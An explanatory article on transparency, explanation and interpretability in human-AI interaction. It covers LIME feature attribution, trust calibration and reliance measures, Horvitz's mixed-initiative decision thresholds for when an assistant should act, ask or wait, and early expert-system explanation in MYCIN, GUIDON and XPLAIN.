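# Transparency and explanation in human-AI interaction: the design guidelines, the studies that tested them, and their link to machine learning interpretability

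## What transparency, explanation and interpretability mean to a user

Transparency in human-AI interaction means giving a person information about an AI system's abilities, reliability, intentions, reasons or sources. Designers have recommended it since the 1970s, when the first expert systems (programs that applied rules gathered from specialists) gave advice to professionals who wanted to know where it came from. The subject is part of human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. It overlaps with machine learning interpretability, where researchers try to understand what happens inside a model. The two fields often use the same terms with different meanings.

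### Five kinds of information

Take an assistant inside an email program. Maria gets a message from a colleague, Daniel, who suggests lunch on Thursday. A panel opens beside it: add a meeting with Daniel, Thursday, 12:00 to 13:00? (Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research built a system of this kind, LookOut, in the 1990s.) Maria can accept the proposal, correct it or dismiss it, and five kinds of information might help her choose:

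- What the system can do. It finds dates and times in English messages and checks them against Maria's calendar. It has no access to Daniel's.
- How often it errs. Over the past month one proposal in five had the wrong day or time, or answered a message that called for no meeting.
- How sure it is now. For this message the model puts the probability that Daniel wants a meeting at 0.80.
- Why it made this proposal. The words "lunch" and "Thursday" counted most.
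- What it will do next. If Maria accepts, the program sends Daniel an invitation at once.

Maria could have any one of these without the others. A system that gets one proposal in five wrong may have very high confidence about one message and very low confidence about another, and she can't tell them apart from the monthly error rate. She also can't tell from the reason for a proposal that clicking will send mail to Daniel. The gap between knowing why a system proposes an action and knowing what the action will do is wider with agents, AI systems that carry out several steps towards a goal, often using tools, with limited supervision.

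Researchers have also categorized this information in other ways. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, list four common approaches: documenting a model, publishing evaluation results, communicating uncertainty and providing explanations. These correspond closely to abilities, error rate, present confidence and reasons, but none corresponds to the next action. In an older scheme from research on autopilots and factory controllers, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, sort the information an operator needs into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and for what range of uses). The 2019 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, a widely used checklist for designers, begin with abilities and error rates.

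### Three words with unsettled meanings

Liao and Vaughan acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of transparency. They adopt the informational sense, which is what people should learn about a model, or a product that contains one, to understand it well enough for their purposes. The definition at the start of this section follows theirs.

Explanation is a narrower term for an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output or behaves as it does. Only one item on Maria's list qualifies. Interpretability means how well people can understand how a model works, and also the research on methods for making models easier to understand.

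Other writers define these terms differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "transparency" only for understanding a model's mechanism, the opposite of a black box, and argues that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) equates interpretability with explainability and defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. It also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons to think a decision is good but may leave out how the system reached it. "Thursday is your quietest day" would justify the lunch proposal even if the model didn't use any information about how busy Maria was.

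*GFGE* (2026), which tries to put explanation methods into one framework, defines interpretability by what a particular observer can understand, and adds that the recipient must still interpret any explanation they receive. For example, a table of model weights may be useless to Maria even if the engineer who trained the model can interpret it perfectly.

Researchers make two further distinctions throughout the literature. First, an explanation may be local, covering one output (why did the model propose this meeting?), or global, covering the model as a whole (what makes it propose meetings in general?). Second, people may understand a model because it is simple enough to read, or because someone has added an explanation afterwards, called a post hoc explanation.

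A readable assistant might follow one rule, which is to propose a meeting if a message contains a weekday and a time. Maria can apply that rule in her head. Lipton calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person can work through every calculation from the input in reasonable time. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that readable models often lose little or no accuracy when the data come in well-defined fields. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts about equally well. Lipton is more cautious and argues that no type of model is guaranteed to be readable, because a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules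 can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

People can't understand a large neural network by reading it, so users usually get a post-hoc explanation. Rudin objects that such an explanation can match the model's outputs but be wrong about how the model computed them. Researchers discuss this problem in terms of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a person.

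### Feature attribution on a four-word email

The most common local explanation is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Suppose Daniel's whole message reads "Maybe lunch Thursday noon" and the model returns its 0.80. The simplest way to score the words is to delete one, run the model again and see how far the probability moves. With invented numbers:

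| Word deleted | Probability without it | Score of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| lunch | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Thursday | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| noon | 0.60 | +0.20 |

"Thursday" contributed most to the proposal, and "Maybe" counted slightly against it. These scores apply only to this message. In a newsletter that closes on Thursday, the same word might score close to zero. Deleting one word at a time can also miss words that matter. If the model needed only a day or an hour, not both, removing either "Thursday" or "noon" alone would change nothing, and both words would score zero although the proposal depended on them.

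Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method that deletes words in combination. They named it LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes many copies of the message with random words missing (a four-word email allows fifteen versions with at least one word left, counting the original), runs the model on each, and then fits a much simpler formula to the results. The formula, g, just adds up a weight for every word present. LIME picks the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

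Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is one altered copy, z′ is the same copy written as a row of ones and zeros for words present and absent, and f(z) is the real model's probability. π(z) is a number that grows as the copy gets closer to the original message, so closer copies count for more. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short enough to read, and the fitted weights are the scores Maria would see. The method requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internals. However, g is an approximation, and if the model's output varies very irregularly even near this one message, no set of weights will describe it well.

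Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but LIME's scores showed that for one post it relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) uses the same case to show how to read a score. A value of 0.15 for "Posting" means that removing the word would lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to about 0.43.

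This discovery is most useful to a developer deciding whether to release the program. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a model enough to deploy it from trusting a prediction enough to act on it. To help people judge the whole model, they show a small set of representative predictions, each with its scores. Maria only needs to decide whether to trust a single prediction. The scores might help her notice, for example, that "Thursday" came from an old message quoted under Daniel's reply.

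### Mental models and trust that matches reliability

How Maria understands this depends on her mental model, her idea of how the assistant behaves, which she uses to predict what it will do. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman did much to establish the term. IxDF's *Mental models* recounts that Norman stressed that a designer never talks to the user directly. The user has only the "system image", the product as it appears, and has to work out the rest.

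Liao and Vaughan distinguish a functional mental model (what the system is for and how to use it) from a structural one (how and why it works). A good mental model should be accurate and complete, but Norman observed that people's models tend to be incomplete and unstable and to rely on simple rules, and once formed they are hard to change. Suppose the assistant has twice got the date wrong in messages that mentioned "next Friday". Maria may conclude that it makes mistakes with Fridays, when the word "next" is causing the errors. She will then reject correct proposals for Friday and accept a wrong one for next Monday.

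Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may distrust a system but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in their own skill.

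Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. When people trust a system less than its capabilities warrant, their distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be about right on average but still too coarse. Lee and See therefore ask for resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and for specificity, so that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. In Maria's case, it would make sense to trust the assistant with "Thursday noon" but doubt it with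 "next Friday".

Some of the experiments they review are directly relevant to what to disclose. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. The review's first recommendation to designers is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

### Why "users trust it more" is not evidence of benefit

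*Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that Lee and See gave examples of inappropriate reliance but did not define appropriate reliance. The usual definition today is accepting a system's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the assistant makes 100 proposals, 80 right and 20 wrong, and its designers add a line of reasons to the panel. We assume that Maria handles the message correctly herself whenever she rejects a wrong proposal.

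| | Right proposals accepted (of 80) | Wrong proposals accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right outcomes (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel without reasons | 60 | 6 | 66 | 74 |
| Panel with reasons | 68 | 18 | 86 | 70 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

When the assistant shows its reasons, Maria accepts 20 more meeting proposals, of which eight are correct and twelve are wrong. A questionnaire would probably show that she also trusts the assistant more. A designer who measured only trust or only acceptance would call the change a success.

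Maria gets her best accuracy score by accepting everything unread, so the score doesn't show whether she can spot an error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point about accurate systems in general, where users who simply comply will perform well whether or not they can spot errors. It also matters how serious the errors are, since a wrong invitation to a client is worse than a lunch that Maria has to enter by hand. Complementary performance is a stricter standard, which requires the person and AI together to do better than either does alone. Here that would take more than 80 right outcomes, and more than Maria gets without the assistant.

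Acceptance figures also include cases where Maria would have made the same choice unaided. To separate these, most researchers now ask participants to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their answer; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures that use both answers. When people start wrong and the advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which they switch. When they start right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their answer. If Maria misreads ten messages that the assistant reads correctly and switches on seven, her relative AI reliance is 0.7. If she reads five others correctly but keeps only two of those readings against wrong advice, her relative self-reliance is 0.4. A single trust rating would not distinguish the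 two, and neither would some behavioural measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes, such as the switch fraction, which counts how often people change their answer to match the advice, whether or not the advice was correct.

Evidence about transparency depends heavily on what the researchers measured. Vignette studies, in which people judge short written descriptions of a product without using it, record preferences, and interviews record what people say they need. Asking people to predict a system's behaviour tests their understanding. Experiments with real decisions can measure reliance, and also task accuracy if the researchers know the right answers. Theoretical arguments, heuristic evaluation (expert inspection of an interface against a list of design rules) and computational tests of explanation methods don't require ordinary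 users. A working prototype shows only that a design is feasible unless it is tested in a user study. The decision experiments also have limits, since 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review recruited novices and seven used a simulated AI.

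## When a system should act, ask or wait: the theory of mixed initiative

Before Maria can accept or reject a proposal, the assistant's designers have to decide when it should make one. It could enter Thursday's lunch in her calendar, ask her first, or leave her to open the calendar herself. Designers call an interface mixed-initiative if either the user or the system may take the next step and each can correct the other. In 1999, Eric Horvitz proposed a theory of when the system should take that step, in response to a dispute about whether software should act on its own at all.

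### Direct manipulation against interface agents

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the result within about a tenth of a second and can undo it. His FilmFinder showed about 1,500 films on one screen, arranged by year and popularity, and users narrowed them down with sliders.

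Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the days each had waited for a treatment plan. Shneiderman's team saw lines of points that they first took for a bug, but the points were people from one county who had all been brought in on the same day in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns, which people see at once. He was more concerned about responsibility. He argued that people who understand and control a display will take responsibility for what they do with it, while talk of intelligent agents blurs who is to blame when something goes wrong. The press release for CHI 97 (1997), one of the two conferences, summarized his view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

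Maes built agents, by which she meant software that learns a person's interests, acts on its own initiative and keeps running while the person does something else. Her group's Letizia followed the links on a web page ahead of the user, looking for topics the user had read about before. Kasbah sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable to put on one display, that new users had no training, and that people had more to keep track of than they could attend to. She said she would leave engine repairs to a mechanic even if her car had a perfect interface for doing them herself.

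She also limited her claim to problems where a mistake, such as recommending a dull web page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. When someone in the audience raised cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman replied that operators who can't predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even if it might have helped.

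Maes and Shneiderman agreed more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said users must understand what an agent does and what its limits are. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms beneath the interface as long as it stayed predictable, and he wanted explanations to be available. But neither offered a way to decide when a particular agent should act.

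### Twelve principles and a scheduling assistant

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed a theory of when a system should act, ask or wait. He thought agents failed because they guessed badly at users' goals, acted at the wrong time, ignored the downsides of acting and gave people too little chance to steer or repair the result. His twelve principles fall roughly into four groups.

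| Concern | Principles |
|---|---|
| Whether to automate | Offer something better than doing the job by hand |
| Deciding under uncertainty | Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals; fit the timing to the user's attention; weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties before acting; ask about key uncertainties; when unsure, do less but do it correctly |
| Keeping errors cheap | Let the user start and stop the service directly; minimise the cost of poor guesses; let the user refine the result |
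| Conduct over time | Behave courteously; remember recent interactions; keep learning from the user |

LookOut, his example, added scheduling to Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, interpreting "tomorrow" as the day after the message was written, and opened a draft appointment for the user to edit or save. If it couldn't find an exact time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. If the probability was in the middle range, it asked whether the user wanted help.

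In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on the probability that the user wanted help. Horvitz compared the intended manner to that of a courteous butler. Users could also turn off the automation and click an icon when they wanted help. They could set the icon to show a red check mark whenever LookOut would otherwise have acted, and hover over the icon to see a summary of the intended action.

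To decide when LookOut should offer help, the team recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening the calendar. This delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, so LookOut waited longer before making an offer on longer messages. Horvitz reports no comparison of people working with and without the system, so he supports the principles only with argument and a working prototype.

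LookOut inferred its user's goal from the text of an email. The Lumière project, which Horvitz and four colleagues described in 1998, inferred the goals of software users from the state of the program, their recent actions and the words of their queries. The decision rule in the 1999 paper can use a probability inferred from either kind of evidence.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that Maria wants a meeting, given the message she is reading. She either wants one or doesn't, and the assistant either acts, by entering the meeting in her calendar, or waits, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz gives each a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user. The values here are invented.

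| | Maria wants a meeting | Maria doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Waiting when she wants a meeting still scores 0.4, because she can schedule it by hand. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(act) = p · u(act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(act, no goal)

EU(wait) = p · u(no act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(no act, no goal)

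As p rises from 0 to 1, each of these traces a straight line. Acting starts low and climbs to 1.0, while waiting starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.4. The system should act to the right of the point where they cross. Setting the two expressions equal and collecting the terms in p gives

p · [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)] = (1 − p) · [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)]

and solving for p gives the threshold:

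p* = [u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / {[u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal)]}

The numerator is what Maria loses when the assistant acts needlessly, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The denominator adds to this what she gains when it acts and she wanted it to, here 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. So p* is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. It is 0.5 if the two are equal and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain.

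The utilities change with the situation, and so does the threshold. Horvitz gives the example of a user absorbed in another task. An unwanted window disrupts that user more, so the threshold rises. A larger screen lowers it, since the window covers less of what the user is looking at. It also falls when the user is in a hurry, because going without help is then worse for them.

### Asking as a third option

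Asking also has two utilities. Suppose it is worth 0.85 if Maria wants a meeting, a little less than making the appointment without asking, and 0.7 if she doesn't, a little less than doing nothing but much more than putting a wrong entry in her calendar. These values give a third line, and the best choice at any probability is the one whose line is highest.

| Probability that Maria wants a meeting | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
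|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.36 | Wait |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.68 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.84 | Act |

Waiting and asking are equally good when 0.9 − 0.5p = 0.7 + 0.15p, which gives p ≈ 0.31. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.15p = 0.2 + 0.8p, which gives p ≈ 0.77. The system therefore waits when p is below 0.31, asks when it is between 0.31 and 0.77, and acts when it is above 0.77. If questions annoyed Maria more, so that asking was worth only 0.65 and 0.5, either waiting or acting would be better than asking at every value of p, and the system should never ask.

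Daniel's message, at 0.80, falls just inside the range for acting. If acting also sent Daniel an invitation that Maria couldn't take back, and this cut the value of a needless action from 0.2 to 0, the upper threshold would rise to about 0.82. The assistant should then ask before acting on the message.

A preview or an undo button has the opposite effect. If it raises the value of a wrong action from 0.2 to 0.6, the loss from acting needlessly falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the threshold between acting and waiting drops from about 0.54 to 0.33. If the system can also ask, the upper threshold falls from 0.77 to 0.40, so a question is worth the interruption only in a narrow range. A designer who makes mistakes easy to reverse can therefore let the system act on much weaker evidence without improving its predictions.

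### What the principles make visible

The principles require the system to show its guess so that Maria can refine it. She also needs to know what the system is about to do in time to stop it. The system must make its uncertainty visible too, which LookOut did through its behaviour rather than with a percentage. It asked a question when it was unsure whether she wanted a meeting, and showed the whole week when it was unsure of the day.

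Horvitz's twelve principles do not include giving the user reasons for the system's actions. Shneiderman had asked for explanations in the debate two years earlier, and the 2019 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction, which take up several of Horvitz's ideas, also recommend them. LookOut could probably have supplied some reasons, since its linear classifier gave each feature of the text a fixed weight. But they might have added little in this application, because the email was on the screen beside the draft appointment and a user could compare the two in a few seconds. Reasons are more useful when checking the output directly is slow or requires knowledge the user lacks.

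### Where the utilities and probabilities come from

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace or bypass by setting the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold implicitly chooses utilities. A user who lets the assistant act only above a probability of 0.9, with no option to ask, is treating a needless action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Probably few people have that ratio in mind, and the paper gives no method for checking whether the defaults match what users care about.

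Under expected utility, a large enough benefit can also outweigh any harm. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that act unprompted, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that no benefit should make up for a lack of permission. They require a verified record of what the user has authorised and rule out any external action the record doesn't cover. A user's habit of accepting proposals doesn't count as authorisation. If Maria has never allowed the assistant to write to her colleagues, it may ask for permission but may not send the invitation.

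Tang and colleagues treat Horvitz's rule as a special case of a more general one and show that a fixed threshold on the probability of need is reliable only if everything else about the decision stays the same. Two messages may both have a 0.80 probability of need, but if one leaves it unclear which Thursday Daniel means, acting on it is worth less. A fixed threshold also fails to account for the full value of waiting, because the system can step in later and Daniel may write again in five minutes with the missing date.

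The probabilities need to be calibrated, which means that of all the messages scored at 0.80, about 80% should be ones where Maria wants a meeting. LookOut's scores can be too high for Maria because half of its training messages were about scheduling, while perhaps only one in five of hers is. Under the even split, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. If scheduling messages are only a quarter as common as the rest, those odds fall to 1 to 1, and the correct probability is 0.50. An assistant that relied on the score of 0.80 would enter the meeting, for an expected utility of 0.60, when asking would have yielded 0.78 and even waiting 0.65.

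### The same rule for language models

The problem recurs with language models because people give them incomplete instructions. A request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget, the departure time and how many stops the traveller will accept. A common fix is to have the model ask a question whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead calculate what the answer would be worth.

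Their method gives the model a list of things the user might want, and the model assigns a probability to each. It finds the best action given those probabilities. Then, for each possible answer to a question, it revises the probabilities and finds the best action again. The average improvement is the value of information, and the model asks the question only if this value exceeds the downside of asking.

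Maria's example gives the same result by this route. At a probability of 0.60, the assistant's best option without asking is to act, which has an expected utility of 0.68. With a truthful answer, it would act if she said yes (1.0) and wait if she said no (0.9), which averages 0.96, so the answer is worth 0.28. The utilities for asking imply that the interruption lowers the utility by 0.15 if she wants a meeting and 0.20 if she doesn't, or 0.17 on average. The net gain is 0.11, which matches the gap between asking and acting in the table above. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) calls the 0.28 expected regret, meaning the loss a person risks by acting without full information, and proposes that people ask clarifying questions when it is large.

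Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned those alternatives for each task. Its advantage disappeared when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini, in the guessing game that mixed animals with diseases, the method scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked scored 0. A correct calculation would on average do at least as well as never asking, so the model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high. Its probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, where a wrong guess mattered less. The method also simplifies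 by giving every question the same penalty, although a tenth question is likely to annoy people more than the first.

Calibration matters as much in *PRISM*, a system that decides whether to offer help to someone who is coding, writing or going about daily life. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate two probabilities, that the person needs help and that they would accept it. The system makes an offer if the chance of acceptance is at least

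C_FA / (C_FA + p_need · C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of missed help and p_need the probability of need. If the need is certain, this has the same form as Horvitz's threshold. With Maria's 0.7 and 0.6 as the two costs it gives 0.54, and if the need is only 50% likely the threshold rises to 0.70.

On 233 recorded sequences of user activity, about 23% of PRISM's offers were unwanted, against 50% for an earlier model trained for the same task. Three language models voted on which offers were wanted, and they agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample. The formula probably accounts for only part of the improvement, since 28% of offers were unwanted with DeepSeek-R1, the model that generated PRISM's training data. When Fu and colleagues tested the thresholds without the rest of the system, a constant threshold of 0.5 had an F1 score, which counts both unwanted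 and missed offers, of 81%, compared with 70% for the formula. They attributed the formula's lower score to poorly calibrated estimates of need.

User corrections play a similar role in this work to an undo button. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a correction as a source of information, so its method, REVOIR, compares asking first with acting and being corrected afterwards. In a test on ambiguous questions with a small Llama model, allowing corrections led REVOIR to ask fewer questions. It also needed fewer clarifications in total, including corrections, than every other method. On household tasks such as cooking breakfast, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

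General reasoning ability alone doesn't seem to produce this behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, prompted in the usual way, asked very few questions once they raised its reasoning effort above low. They suggest that it used the extra computation to write a better answer to its own reading of the request. In all these tests, another language model played the user. Human checkers agreed with its decisions to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. But a simulated user doesn't get tired of questions, and the researchers call trials with real users an important next step.

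Long tasks make the burden of a question even harder to judge. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that the recent theories all imply that a clarification's value depends on its timing, but that none included a measurement of this. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent can search for a missing detail itself, which takes time but leaves the person free to help with the other tasks, or it can ask and keep working until the answer arrives. If Maria has four agents running, the burden of a question about lunch depends partly on what the other three need from her.

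## Early explanation systems and the first studies of their users

LookOut's users could check a proposed appointment against the email beside it. Physicians who consulted expert systems in the 1970s could not check a diagnosis as quickly, so developers added commands for asking how the system had reached a conclusion. In 1995 there was still little evidence about how the answers affected users.

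### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organism was causing an infection and how to treat it. Its medical knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules supplied by specialists. For example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), Rule 9 identifies it as *Neisseria* with a certainty factor of 0.8, a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

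The program reasoned backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity and checked whether each rule's conditions held. If this was unknown for a condition, finding out became a new goal, which the program pursued through further rules or questions to the physician. It kept a "history tree" of every goal, every rule it had tried, and the reason any rule had failed.

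The WHY and HOW commands let the physician move around this tree. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program finds the rule that needs the answer, Rule 37, and prints it in English. The program has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

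Typing WHY again moves up one level, to Rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism. HOW moves down, so when the physician asks how the program established the point about oxygen, it cites Rule 27. If asked about the staining result, the program replies that the physician supplied it in answer to question 11.

The program generated these explanations automatically. The specialists' rules all drew on a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule, including new ones. The explanations came from the same rules that had produced the conclusion, which made them more faithful to the program's reasoning than most later explanations.

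Physicians could also type questions in ordinary English, which the program matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. They could ask "why not" questions, such as why the program had ruled out streptococcus. To answer, the program looked for rules that would have concluded streptococcus and reported what had prevented it from using them. Scott and colleagues first published this work in 1977, so explanation systems have answered "why not" questions for almost as long as "why" questions.

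Scott and colleagues based their design on the premise that specialists would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions, but they did not set out to test this.

### The reasons behind the rules

Clancey soon found a limit to these explanations when he tried to teach with them. He built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules with medical students, and was surprised by how little the explanations could do for a student. His best-known example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. A student who asked why could get the rule itself, but the rule leaves out the following chain of reasons:

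1. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth.
2. The child's permanent teeth turn dark.
3. People regard this as an undesirable change to the body.
4. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

MYCIN didn't need any of these steps to give the right advice, so no one had put them in. In response to the command WHY, the program could only report which rule used a fact and what that rule concluded. A student was more likely to want to know why anyone should believe the rule, and the program had no information to answer that question.

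The program also couldn't explain the order of its questions. It tried rules in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 mentions alcoholism and Rule 543 mentions steroids. In other cases the order reflected a medical strategy. Whoever wrote Rule 543 listed "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial", and the program followed that order but had no record of the reasons for it. A student watching the questions couldn't tell whether their order was deliberate.

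Adding the missing reasons was hard. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly didn't normally go through those steps. The intermediate steps are the same for every patient, so an experienced physician can skip them. The explanations also have no natural stopping point, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the chemistry of molecular bonding.

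Clancey's solution was to connect each rule to something the learner already understood. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a familiar story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to a particular bacterium, the program explained that alcoholism can let organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and that it weakens the patient's defences, but left the reader to infer the rest of the connection.

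An explanation can help a learner in this way even if it is false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey noted that biological research had discredited this explanation but that it was still a good way to remember the rule. He also doubted that all the rules should be rewritten in causal terms. Physicians often can't confirm how an organism travelled through the body and instead infer its route from the diagnosis, so a program that had to establish each causal step first might reason less efficiently.

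In 1981, Wallis and Shortliffe described a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and used each rule's complexity and importance to fit its explanations to the user. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled that in the 1970s he and his colleagues had thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. By 1993 he regarded it as a design rationale written after the fact, which helps people interpret and improve a rule but doesn't prove it correct.

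### XPLAIN and the design rationale

William Swartout of MIT reached a similar diagnosis by listening to users. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not far above the useful ones. In spring 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say aloud any question that occurred to them, and he tried to answer. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, made no formal analysis of the recordings but found three main kinds of question:

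- How the program worked. One person asked how it had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body.
- Why its advice was reasonable. Another asked why it wanted a temporary reduction in the dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.
- What the program's own questions meant. Asked whether a patient's kidney function was "stable", one person wondered whether that included function that was abnormal but not changing.

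The existing advisor could answer only the first kind of question, by translating its code into English. If the patient's blood calcium was above 10, for instance, it reported setting "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and adding hypercalcemia (high blood calcium) to "the reasons of reduction". This mixed medicine with bookkeeping, and a physician would have had trouble separating the two. The program could not report that calcium makes the drug more dangerous, because its code did not contain that fact. Swartout compared the program to a person who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

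The programmer had known the reason when writing the code, so Swartout looked for a way to preserve it. With XPLAIN, he had another program write the advisor and record each decision it made. This automatic programmer used two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held medical facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles held general methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects.

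The automatic programmer broke the goal of administering digitalis into narrower goals, one of which was to anticipate poisoning. To apply the principle about harmful conditions, it searched the domain model for every condition that fitted. It found two, low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. It stored the tree of goals along with the facts it had matched.

When a physician asked why the finished advisor had asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN traced the current step back through this tree. It answered that low potassium and digitalis have the same effect on the heart, that this effect may lead to the dangerous rhythm, and that the advisor therefore lowers the dose. If the physician then asked the same about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium.

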